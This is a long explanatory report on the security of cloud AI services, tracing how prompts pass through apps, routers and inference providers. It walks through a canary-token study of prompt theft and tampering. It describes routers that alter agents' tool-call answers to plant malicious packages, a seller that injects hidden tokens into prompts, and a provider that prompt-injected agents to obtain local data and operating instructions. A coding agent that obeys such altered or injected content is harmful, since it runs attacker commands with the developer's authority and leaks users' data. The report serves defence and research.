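# Security of cloud AI services and the platforms that send them data

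## How a cloud AI service works and who can attack it

A cloud AI service runs a trained model on a company's computers and answers requests sent over the internet. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way, as do thousands of smaller products whose makers have no model of their own and pay a larger company for each answer. The strongest models need far more hardware than a phone or an office server has, so most people use them remotely. They send questions, contracts and medical results to machines they do not control, often through companies they have never heard of.

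Text sent to a cloud AI service can take two routes. It goes to the model as part of a request, and an answer comes back, usually within seconds. Some of that text may also be stored and later used, in a much slower process, to train a new model. What an attacker can do depends mostly on which parts of these routes they can access.

### The path of one request

Suppose a woman photographs a blood test and asks a small health app what one of the figures means. The photograph and question start on her phone, where she, the app and any malicious software on the phone can read them. The app then connects to its maker's server using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. The app and the server agree on a secret key, which the sender uses to scramble the data and the receiver uses to unscramble it. This is called encryption in transit. Whoever runs the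 Wi-Fi network or the cables beyond it can learn only which machines are exchanging messages, when, and roughly how large the messages are.

The TLS session ends at the app maker's server, where the text becomes readable again so that the server can process it. The server checks the woman's account, fetches her earlier conversation and adds the app maker's own instructions, perhaps to use plain language and avoid a diagnosis. The conversation and instructions become part of the prompt, which is everything sent to a model in one request, including the user's text, attached files and the application's instructions. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, call such a product an LLM-integrated application (LLM stands for large language model), since the user never addresses the model directly. The server usually also keeps a copy of the conversation so that she can reread it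 later.

The server passes the prompt on through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program requests work from another. It also sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the app maker's account, which is billed for the request.

The request often goes next to a router, a service that takes requests through one interface and forwards them to many model companies. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) lists OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Cloudflare AI Gateway and Portkey among the well-known ones. App makers use routers so they can switch models without rewriting their software, and so requests can go to another provider when one fails. A reseller sits in the same position, passing its customers' requests to a model someone else runs.

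*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a router handles a request. The router checks the caller's credential, picks one of its own accounts with a model company, attaches the key for that account, forwards the request, relays the answer and records how much the caller used. To do this, it ends the incoming TLS session and opens a separate one to the model company. In normal operation, the router therefore holds every customer's full exchange in memory in readable form for as long as the request lasts.

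The request then reaches the inference provider. Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer, and the provider does this for others on hardware it owns or rents. The provider ends the last TLS session, checks the key and cuts the text into tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers bill by. Each token becomes a number, but anyone with the model's vocabulary list can turn the numbers back into words, so this step doesn't hide the text. The numbers go to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. GPU memory also holds the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up.

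A group of GPUs typically serves many customers, called tenants, at once. The hardware may belong to another company. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the cloud company, the administrators of the machines and the other tenants as separate threats to a model running there.

Homomorphic encryption would in principle let the provider compute on text that stays encrypted. But Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times, which rules it out for large language models, so the model works on readable text. The practical alternative to homomorphic encryption is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the hardware whose memory even the machine's operator should be unable to read.

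The service also logs each request. The log records at least the account, the time and the number of tokens, which the provider needs for billing. It may also include the prompt and the answer, for debugging or catching abuse, which creates another readable copy of the blood test. Some providers offer zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and answers after processing the request.

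The answer returns by the same stops, usually a few tokens at a time. Each stop decrypts it and encrypts it again for the next. In this example, the text crosses three encrypted links but is unencrypted in four places, even if TLS works perfectly: the phone, the app maker's server, the router and the provider. TLS lets each receiver check that nobody altered the data after it left the previous stop, but not what the previous stop did with it. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) points out that no provider enforces a cryptographic check all the way from the user's software to the model. The user's software therefore cannot tell if the router replaces the answer.

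A swapped answer would give the woman with the blood test bad advice. It can do more harm when it goes to an agent, which is a program that lets a model act through tools. The answer an agent receives may be a tool call, such as an instruction to install a software package. Xie and colleagues note that a coding agent runs these commands on the developer's machine with the developer's own authority. Anyone who can edit the answer can therefore run commands on that machine.

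Encryption in storage has a similar limit. In *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services*, Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay (2024) sort protection by whether the data is in transit, at rest (on a disk) or in use (in the processor and its memory). The seven large cloud companies they compare all encrypt stored data, so a thief who steals a disk can't read it. But the health app must decrypt old chats to show them, and an intruder who takes over the app's server can usually get them decrypted the same way.

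### The training path

Companies also train their models on customer data, which can include stored chats, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of answers, and files that businesses upload. Whether a company trains on a given chat depends on its terms and often on a setting in the user's account.

The company first selects records from storage. Software, sometimes with human help, then removes duplicates, errors and personal details. People may label the examples or rank competing answers. A training program adjusts the model's weights to fit the examples, and the company tests the new version before putting it into service. The staff and contractors who do this work can read the text, and encryption in transit protects it only while it moves between machines.

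Most of this is fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A model company can fine-tune on many users' chats and give everyone the result, or a business can pay to fine-tune a private version on its own documents. Moia and colleagues describe the process as a loop in which the company monitors the running service, gathers feedback, trains on it, and deploys the changed model. A business that only wants a model to use its documents can instead use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software keeps the documents in a database and pastes relevant passages into the prompt when a question arrives. RAG doesn't change the weights, so the business can remove a document by deleting it from the database. There is no comparably simple way to remove a document from a model's weights.

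That difference matters because models memorise some of what they train on. Moia and colleagues warn that a model can reproduce personal information, API keys or a company's private data in its answers, so one customer's text could in principle appear in another customer's chat. Anyone whose web page, chat or rating ends up in the training set can also try to change the next model's behaviour, an attack known as data poisoning.

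### What there is to protect

Security engineers classify harm by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can learn the content. Integrity means that nobody without permission can change data or software unnoticed. Availability means that the service works when users need it. Encryption protects confidentiality, and digital signatures and checksums protect integrity. Luqman and colleagues observe that no cryptographic technique secures availability. Companies rely on backups and spare capacity instead.

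Prompts, answers and stored chats can contain anything a person might type or attach, including passwords. They need protection from tampering as well as disclosure, since an altered answer about a drug dose could do more damage than a leaked one. Training data need protection from theft and tampering too. The weights are the model company's most valuable property. Chrapek and colleagues put the cost of training and fine-tuning alone at tens of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies the file has the model. An API key is a short string that lets anyone who holds it send requests at the owner's expense. Attackers can also steal computing time with someone else's key, or exhaust it so that legitimate customers get no answer.

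Some attacks do not fit neatly under these headings. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, changes neither the weights nor the software, but Moia and colleagues count it as a failure of integrity because the model no longer behaves as its developers designed it to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a separate category for misuse.

### The attackers

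The table lists who can attack such a service and which of the nine cases in the following sections covers each attacker. A side channel, listed in the row on other tenants, leaks information through the timing, size or another by-product of a computation.

| Attacker | What they can see | What they can change | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network observer, such as a Wi-Fi operator or internet provider | Addresses, message sizes and timing, but no text | Can delay or block traffic; cannot alter it unnoticed while TLS holds | Guessing the subject of an encrypted chat from its traffic |
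| Other tenant on the same hardware | Their own requests, plus side channels from their neighbours | Normally nothing; possibly the whole platform if the walls between tenants fail | Recovering another customer's prompt from a shared cache; Breaking out of one customer's model into the hosting platform |
| Author of content the model reads, such as a web page or an email | Nothing directly; whatever they can trick the model into sending out | The answer, and any action the model's tools permit; later models, if the content enters training data | Hidden instructions in documents and images sent to a model; Tampering with a model through training data and user feedback |
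| Intermediary: app maker, router or reseller | Full prompts and answers, and any secrets in them | Prompt, answer, choice of model and usage record | Prompts stolen between the user and the model |
| Intruder at the provider or the app maker | Whatever the invaded system stores or processes: chats, files, keys, weights | The same things, if the intruder can write as well as read | Conversations exposed by chat applications and their storage |
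| Provider, honest but curious | Everything it processes | Nothing, by assumption | Hardware that hides the prompt from the provider |
| Provider, dishonest | Everything it processes | Answers, the model in use, logs and promises about deletion | Hardware that hides the prompt from the provider |
| Malicious customer | Their own answers, possibly enough of them to imitate the model | Ratings and uploads that feed training; another customer's bill, with a stolen key | Tampering with a model through training data and user feedback; Stolen API keys and models copied through the API |

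One person can belong in several rows of the table. A tenant who breaks out of their assigned part of the machine becomes an intruder at the provider, and an intermediary who copies an API key can then pose as a customer.

The distinction between a curious and a dishonest provider comes from cryptography. An honest-but-curious party follows the rules of the service but studies the data it handles. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) argues for assuming that cloud companies behave this way because they depend on their customers' trust, which any detected tampering would destroy. This is a reasonable argument that they won't tamper, since somebody may notice a wrong answer. But it gives little reason to think they won't read the data, which customers cannot detect, and it hardly applies to an anonymous reseller with no reputation to lose.

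Researchers who study routers therefore assume that a router may be dishonest. *VeriRouter* (2026) considers a router that may send a request to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one, favour a business partner's models, or insert sponsored content. Xie and colleagues likewise treat the router's operator as malicious. Both papers assume that the provider is honest, and the *VeriRouter* design also depends on the router and the provider not colluding. A defence against a dishonest router may therefore not protect against a dishonest provider. For each defence in the cases below, it is useful to check whom the customer still has to trust.

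### How researchers have mapped the threats

This picture of the attackers is fairly recent. *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud* (2020), a systematic review, selected 31 papers from 4,384 search results, of which 19 dealt with attacks, six with defences and six with both. The attacks included copying a model through its API, planting hidden behaviour during training and giving an image classifier pictures that it gets wrong. The review lists no attack in which an intermediary reads the customer's prompts. At the time, customers mostly sent cloud services pictures to classify and tables of figures, and researchers worried more about protecting the model than about protecting the data customers sent to it.

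The 2024 survey by Luqman and colleagues also identifies the parties involved: a data owner, a model owner, a model consumer and an adversary. It draws trust boundaries where data pass from a party someone trusts to one they do not. Their main criticism is that cloud companies protect models with the same guarantees they already offered for ordinary data, such as encrypting files and connections. These measures cannot stop a customer from learning about the training data by querying the finished model.

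Moia and colleagues focus on language models. They screened 2,003 unique references from their search and ended with 198, including 42 that they found through citations in other papers. They listed 52 threats, of which 28 were to integrity, 17 to confidentiality and seven to availability. They then applied STRIDE, a checklist long used in software security. Its letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (acting without leaving a trace that proves it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have).

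In one of their examples, a cloud application solves mathematics problems by having a model write code and then running it. They scored each threat with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which goes up to 10. The highest score, 7.1, went to an attacker who words a problem so that the model writes harmful code. Impersonating a user and abusing shared infrastructure each scored 6.4, a malicious insider 6.3, poisoned feedback 5.4 and a fake server 5.1. For a chatbot that runs entirely on the user's device, impersonation scored only 5.0, because the attacker needs the device itself or malware on it.

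These numbers rank the threats only roughly. Moia and colleagues concede that CVSS cannot express how much worse the insider threat becomes when the machines belong to another company, whose staff the customer cannot know or vet. To counter repudiation, they recommend logging every query so that attackers leave traces, but if the logs include the text of the queries, an intruder could steal that too.

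People who build and defend these systems can use two public catalogues. One is the Top 10 of risks for applications that use language models, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. For the latest edition, OWASP (2026) checked the experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media, the risks in order are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (giving a system more permissions than its task requires), supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical indexes behind RAG), and improper output handling. Hidden context includes material such as the health app's own instructions, which OWASP advises developers to treat as discoverable and keep free of passwords.

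Prompt injection, in which text or images make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's, ranks first on OWASP's list for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not make the list on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if experts overrated the danger, and incident data cannot show which explanation is right. Sensitive information disclosure ranks second, and its ranking by experts closely matches the incident data. The list has no separate category for a router that reads its customers' prompts, so this risk would have to go under disclosure or supply chain.

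The other catalogue is ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE. It collects attackers' tactics and techniques from real attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional computer intrusions. ATLAS breaks an attack into steps rather than ranking risks as OWASP does. In release 2026.07 (MITRE, 2026), one group of techniques, called AI Model Access, covers how an attacker gains some level of access to a model. The catalogue is growing quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 new case studies from a single project, and a move to monthly releases.

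### Who is responsible for what

Cloud companies publish "shared responsibility" models that set out which protections customers must provide themselves. Microsoft divides an AI product into a platform layer (the model, its weights and the machines), an application layer (the software that builds prompts and connects to data) and a usage layer (what people do with it). Whoever runs a layer is generally responsible for securing it.

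How much the customer runs depends on the type of service it buys. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished product such as Microsoft's Copilot, and Microsoft runs both the platform and the application. With platform as a service, the customer writes its own application and calls a model that Microsoft hosts, and the two share responsibility for the model's design, tuning and integration. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents computing hardware. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a version in which the customer picks a foundation model and trains it on its own data, and so takes on most of the work of securing it. In all of Microsoft's arrangements, the customer is responsible for identities, devices, access and rules of use.

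Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products because these leave the customer the least to secure. Microsoft sells these products, but the advice is sensible for a firm without security specialists. Such a firm hands over more to Microsoft, however, which then runs both the application that assembles the prompts and the model that processes them.

The maker of the health app is both a customer of the model company and a supplier to the woman with the blood test. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, expects a company in that position to obey the model company's terms and make sure its users do too. Such a company must also secure its application, control who can log in, protect customers' data and keep audit logs.

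Microsoft's three layers have no obvious place for a router. If the router's operator copies the woman's question, the model company can say that it received a valid request from a paying account. The app maker has the weakest excuse, because it chose the router and sent it the prompt. The woman can choose the app, decide what to photograph and protect her password, but she cannot choose the router and will not know it exists unless the app maker tells her.

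## Prompts stolen between the user and the model

Routers and inference providers can read every prompt they handle, and their customers normally cannot tell whether anyone has done so. To detect misuse, a team led by HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets and waited to see who would use them. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, which Dragos published in November 2026, Moore (2026) reported break-ins at three providers, theft of prompts, and companies that had ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings.

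### How the test worked

The fake secrets were canary tokens, unique decoys that nobody has an honest reason to use. Any use of one reveals that someone has read the place where it was hidden. Thinkst, which runs a free service for making canary tokens, has offered decoy keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, since 2017. A program uses an AWS key to get into an account, much as a person uses a password. Amazon accepts the decoy key as genuine, but the account behind it is empty, and the decoy's owner gets an alert when somebody logs in with it.

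Companies usually plant canaries in their own systems. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes putting one AWS key at the organisation level and another in each code repository, so that an alert shows which repository an intruder has read. Moore's team applied the same method to prompts. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each prompt sent between July and November carried its own web links and credentials. If someone tried one of the keys, the team could look up which prompt had contained it and which provider had received that prompt.

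This narrows down the source of a leak but doesn't always identify it, because a prompt sent through a router passes through at least two companies, and any of them could have leaked it. Researchers have to compare routes to tell which one did. If links leak from prompts sent to one company's models regardless of which host runs them, but not from prompts sent to other models on the same hosts, suspicion falls on the company that made the models.

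A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence than the use of a planted key, because many automatic systems open links, including malicious-website filters, search tools, chat programs that build previews, and models working as agents. A visit shows that some system extracted the address from the prompt, but no person may have seen the rest. Timing helps to identify innocent visits. A search tool normally fetches pages while answering a question, but one large US provider was still visiting a planted link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

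Logging in with a key is harder to explain as innocent. Some security tools check whether a key they find still works, but they have no reason to create new users in the account.

The method can only undercount theft, because it misses thieves who copy prompts but never try the secrets in them, such as those who want business plans or medical details rather than passwords. If a thief takes *n* of the planted prompts and tries the secret in each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the researchers detect the theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Planting many prompts therefore helps. With 200 stolen prompts, the researchers would detect a thief who tries only one secret in a hundred about 87% of the time. But if *p* is zero, no number of prompts will reveal the theft, so a provider where no canary was triggered may still have a thief who has not yet tried the secrets.

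Most thieves don't seem that patient. Krebs on Security (2023) quotes Haroon Meer, the founder of Thinkst, as saying that when attackers find a key to a victim's cloud account, "it's really hard for them not to try it once."

### Intruders at three providers

Attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, and none knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in began in mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the fullest account of the largest break-in. The intruder took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, and those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys.

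The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran. An intruder on the machines running the model would not have seen those requests, so Dragos concluded that this one was copying traffic where it first arrived. Dragos also says the attackers almost certainly took real customers' prompts. It is hard to see how they could have avoided it, since the bait travelled in the same stream as those prompts and the thief in the October case took the whole stream.

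The attacker tested some keys within hours. They listed the account's storage, searched Amazon's services for holding passwords, tried to create keys for Bedrock (Amazon's own AI service) and tried to add users, which would have preserved their access if the owner cancelled the original key. In all, they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. On 1 November the attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, but only to confirm that stolen keys still worked. One attacker appears to have had access to two of the providers, since a single rented server used secrets from both.

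Dragos did not name the three companies. OpenRouter, which had routed some of the prompts, responded on 22 November. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter said it had dropped three providers, notified all potentially affected customers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is a provider's entry point for a particular model). It also said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

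OpenRouter removed some of the 125 endpoints because the researchers had flagged their providers, and others as a precaution, so the number is not a count of broken promises. OpenRouter has not named the three providers it dropped, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, points out that neither company has said whether they are the same three that had the break-ins.

Three providers, Together AI, Novita and Phala, have published their own notices, which OpenRouter lists. Phala's incident involved a server meant to offer hardware protection. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns some of the prompts that customers sent to its shared inference service in June and July. Together AI traced the leak to a coding agent that saved a credential in the public history of a repository on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The credential gave access to a private repository on Hugging Face,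 a site that hosts models and datasets, where Together AI kept samples of customers' prompts. Someone downloaded the samples and searched them for passwords and keys.

According to Cornelißen, the affected requests went to the models MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mostly on four days between 24 June and 14 July. The thief did not need access to the machines that ran those models, because a copy of the prompts was stored elsewhere, protected by a single credential that a coding agent exposed. Together AI has since tightened its rules for coding agents and made ZDR the default for new accounts. Customers with older accounts should check whether it is turned on.

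### Resellers who switched on logging

Other people in the test read prompts without breaking into any system. In an inference marketplace, resellers offer access to models, and each request goes to the reseller that charges least. Dragos found that a seller could list a popular model at a low price, turn on request logging and keep the requests it received.

The sellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to the researchers' decoy servers as the administrator. The same machine then tested several of the planted AWS keys. This work was clumsy, which is probably why Dragos could describe it in such detail. A professional would not log in from home, so these amateurs may only be the easiest sellers to trace.

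Sending requests to the lowest bidder also makes the problem worse, because it tends to favor dishonest sellers. An honest reseller has to charge enough to cover what it pays for the model. A seller who can make money from the prompts can charge less, and so can one who pays nothing because the access is stolen. Dragos says some of the cheap capacity on these marketplaces is stolen.

Avoiding such marketplaces is not always enough. One of the keys that the Mac in France tested had gone through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without its customers' knowledge. The router's operator has told Dragos that it no longer does this. The researchers also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems that they could not identify. Many may be ordinary rented servers doing legitimate work, but customers cannot have agreed to the privacy terms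 of a company that nobody can identify.

### The links that MiniMax opened

Moore's team also found that a Chinese AI company's systems had fetched the planted links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models between July and October. Among requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR, the share was about two-thirds. The marked requests were therefore no safer than the rest, and perhaps somewhat less safe, although the routes they took could explain the difference. The company's systems also fetched links from prompts that the researchers had sent to US hosting companies reselling its models.

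Dragos's write-up did not name the company. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified it as MiniMax, which makes the M-series models. By then, OpenRouter had emailed customers to warn that third parties might have read prompts sent to MiniMax models and the models' answers. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that the test links were opened between 40 and 130 hours after the prompts were sent, and that OpenRouter advised customers to replace any keys they had sent.

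MiniMax responded with a notice on 24 November. According to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said that a security monitor had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax acknowledged that some of these requests were marked ZDR. It has switched off the monitor on the forwarding routes it has confirmed and deleted the addresses from its logs. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that anyone outside had received the rest of the prompts or the answers.

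This is a reasonable explanation for much of what Dragos saw. Providers do look for customers who use their models to build scams, and one way to check a link is to visit it. A delay of two to five days would fit a program that works through a backlog.

One other observation is harder to explain. A program on a different cloud later tried to clone private code repositories that the prompts mentioned, and did so only for this company's models. Cloning downloads a complete copy of the code and its history, which a tool checking for malicious websites has little reason to do. The program might belong to someone else who had obtained the links, or be part of another MiniMax system that the notice does not cover. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026), published three days after the notice, still attributed the visits to unidentified parties.

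Many private links work like passwords because anyone who has the address can open the document. So even if the explanation is complete, the monitor kept the most sensitive part of any prompt that contained such a link.

The Hacker News also reports that someone posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt containing it. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have looked up the rest in a copy kept since the prompt was sent. The Hacker News infers that this was a copy of the full prompt, but a log of only the extracted links, like the one MiniMax describes, would also have been enough. The report does not connect the chat to any named company.

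### What a ZDR flag can bind

When a developer sets OpenRouter's `provider.zdr` option to true, the router picks only from endpoints that it lists as zero data retention (ZDR). The option filters endpoints rather than attaching a flag to the prompt that every machine on the way obeys. The protection consists of each listed provider's promise not to retain data, and OpenRouter's judgement that the provider will keep that promise.

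A privacy promise can fail when a provider passes the request on. Novita, an inference provider that offers MiniMax's models, said that a routing error had sent some requests to MiniMax's own service without customers expecting it, and that others might have read or stored them. A customer could have checked Novita's privacy terms and still had no agreement with MiniMax. Dragos concludes that a privacy flag binds only the first company in the chain. A provider could extend it by contract to every company it uses, but the customer would be relying on contracts it never sees.

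ZDR can also cover less than its name suggests, because the promise generally applies only to routine storage. Billing records are one exception, and security checks are another, as MiniMax's monitor shows. To find out what the promise covers, customers need to ask about logs and abuse monitoring as well as the main store of conversations.

These promises don't bind an intruder. Some of the requests stolen in the break-ins carried the ZDR flag, and Moore concluded that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." That is true of an intruder who copies requests as they arrive, like the one in October, because the provider has to hold the readable text at least briefly. It is too strong for a theft like Together AI's, where the thief took stored samples, which could not have included a prompt that was never stored. When a provider honours ZDR, an intruder can take only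 the traffic that passes while they are inside, which is much less than they could take from a company with years of prompts on its disks.

Customers cannot see whether a provider honours a zero data retention (ZDR) promise. A canary prompt can expose a broken promise, but an untriggered canary does not prove that the provider kept its word. OpenRouter plans to run canary tests continuously, check network routes for undisclosed forwarding, and require assurances and validation before it restores ZDR status to the endpoints it removed. This should catch careless providers. A dishonest one might learn to recognise the test prompts and leave them alone, so the tests will work best if they look like ordinary traffic and come from ordinary accounts.

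The developer Senko Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, calls the flag "sort of a wish, not a hard rule." He argues that there was no security breach and that the system worked as designed, but some providers broke their word. His account fits the resellers and the MiniMax links fairly well, but not the three providers with intruders in their systems. A router can remove a provider that breaks its promises, but intruders can still steal customers' prompts from a provider that intends to honor ZDR.

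Chinese rules in force since August 2023 forbid providers of generative AI services from unlawfully keeping records that can identify a user, or unlawfully sharing users' records with others. The rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not protect a customer in Europe who uses a Chinese model through an American host.

### Routers that alter the answer

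A company that can read a prompt can usually change it too. While tracing routes, Dragos found a seller that was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens, or several hundred words, to every prompt. Customers generally pay by the token, so they may have been paying for this text. It could also have changed the answers, since the model processes it along with the customer's own text.

Changing the answer is more dangerous when it goes to an agent that runs commands. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They bought access to 28 routers from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public forums. One of the paid routers and eight of the free ones inserted malicious code into their answers. Seventeen routers used AWS canary keys that the researchers had planted, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose secret key had passed through it.

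Nine out of 428 is about 2%. That rate applies to the kind of cheap and free services a cautious business would avoid, and is little evidence about large commercial routers. It is still a bad rate for an individual developer looking for a bargain.

The change can be very small. If the model's answer includes a command for a coding agent to install a well-known software package, the router can replace the package's name with a similar one that the attacker controls and leave the rest of the answer alone. The command still looks like an ordinary installation, and the code may work as the developer expects. Two of the routers tampered with answers only under particular conditions, so a developer who tried them briefly would have seen only clean answers.

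Liu and colleagues tested three defences that the customer can run without help from the provider. One blocks any risky command that is not on an approved list. Another checks for answers that seem unusual, and the third keeps a log that nobody can edit afterwards, which helps explain an attack but does not prevent it. The approved list gives the strongest protection, but it interrupts the agent whenever it needs something new. It also relies on someone having checked the packages on the list. None of these defences proves that the answer came from the model, which would require the provider to sign it.

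Established companies have also used their position to take data from customers' machines. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). As with MiniMax's monitor, the stated purpose was security, in this case preventing abuse, and the method was to collect information that customers had not agreed to share.

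### Paying for one model and getting another

A dishonest intermediary can also save money by swapping in a cheaper model, without altering the text. A milder version is to compress the advertised model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, so that it needs less memory. The compressed model usually gives similar answers but can do worse on difficult tasks.

Asking a model for its name is not a reliable way to identify it, since models often get this wrong and the intermediary can tell them what to reply. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts, several times each, to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. Models choose their words partly at random, so even identical models can give different answers. The tester therefore checks whether the two sets of answers, taken as a whole, could plausibly have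 come from the same source. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from those of the weights Meta had released.

The test shows that at 11 of the endpoints, customers were getting something other than the published model, but it does not show whether anyone meant to deceive them. Compression, a software bug or a different setting for how the model picks its words would each produce such a result.

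Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model, such as GPT or Claude, so they have to use the official service as the reference for comparison. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to closed models. It found 17 of them used in 187 academic papers and examined three closely. Those services failed nearly half of its tests of model identity. Some published research may therefore report results for a model that the researchers never used.

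An intermediary could be harder to detect if it sent only some requests to a cheaper model. If it diverts one request in 20 at random, a tester who sends ten prompts has about a 60% chance of getting no responses from the cheaper model. Sending more prompts makes detection more likely but costs money, and an intermediary that recognises the test can send those prompts to the real model.

### What a customer can do

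The most useful step for a router user is to choose the inference provider by name. Rašić notes that OpenRouter advertises more than 600 models from over 80 providers, and by default a request may go to any provider that hosts the chosen model. If the customer fixes the provider, requests will fail when that provider is down, and the customer still can't control where the provider sends the text next. For sensitive work, Dragos recommends dealing directly with the company that runs the model and avoiding reseller marketplaces altogether.

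Customers should then check what their privacy settings do. On OpenRouter, turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on customers' data, but still allows those that only store it. To exclude providers that may store data, a developer has to change `provider.data_collection` from its default, `allow`, to `deny`. Dragos advises confirming that a setting changes where requests go. A developer can do this by sending the same request with the setting on and off and comparing which provider answers. If the setting makes no difference, either the default was already strict or the setting isn't working.

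Canaries let a small company run a version of Dragos's test on itself. It can make decoy AWS keys with a free service, put them in some of its prompts and record which request carried which key. An alert is much more informative if each provider, or better each request, gets its own key. The company should treat any alert as an incident and replace any real secrets sent by the same route. Keeping the decoys away from agents that can run commands helps avoid false alarms, since an agent might try a key itself.

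Keeping real secrets out of prompts is safer still. A coding assistant rarely needs a working password to explain why a program fails, and software can replace keys and private links with placeholders before a request leaves the company. Atlas Cloud, a reseller of MiniMax's models, has told customers who used M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash on its platform to treat every secret they sent to those models as exposed, and to check both prompts and answers for secrets.

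The woman with the blood test cannot replace her medical results the way a stolen key can be replaced in minutes. When the prompt itself is the secret, the only remedy is to be more selective about where to send it. Taiwan's central government bars its staff from giving generative AI confidential or personal information, except when using closed models that run on its own premises in an environment it has confirmed as secure. Hong Kong tells officials not to enter classified or personal data into outside AI platforms.

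A business can also run an open model on its own hardware with free software such as Ollama or llama.cpp. If it uses Ollama, it should check that cloud mode is off, because that mode sends prompts to someone else's machines. The cheapest complete computer Dragos lists, NVIDIA's DGX Spark, costs $6,950. Dragos thinks most teams can justify the expense only for their most sensitive work.

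## Conversations exposed by chat applications and their storage

Most chat applications keep their users' conversations, so an intruder who gains access to the storage can get everything a user has typed since opening the account.

A long chat history also reveals more than its messages would separately. The woman with the blood test sent one photograph today, but her older chats might contain her address, the names of her medicines and a draft letter to her employer about sick leave. Together these would identify her and describe her illness. Fox News notes that many people treat AI chats like private journals or therapists. A thief can also search years of text for passwords in seconds.

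Some apps carry facts from one conversation into the next. Tenable's *HackedGPT* explains that ChatGPT's memory feature, which is on by default, saves details that the user asks it to remember and others that the system selects as important. The model receives these memories before each response, so an attacker who gets into a new conversation may learn things the user mentioned in an old one. Tenable found ways to extract private information from memories.

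### The shared chat that could take over an account

ChatGPT users can publish a conversation as a web page and share the link. In October 2026, the security company Parameter Labs built a shared conversation that ran the company's script in the browser of anyone who opened it while signed in. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes the attack, which combined several small weaknesses.

Browsers keep websites apart by their addresses. After someone logs in to ChatGPT, the browser lets only scripts running as part of chatgpt.com read that person's chats. Parameter Labs therefore had to get its script to run there.

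The exposure started with ChatGPT's Preview feature, which turns code in a conversation into a small working web page. Because that code could do almost anything, ChatGPT runs it in a sandbox, a restricted frame with a different address. The preview cannot read the ChatGPT page around it, but it can send that page messages, which is a normal way for parts of a web page to communicate.

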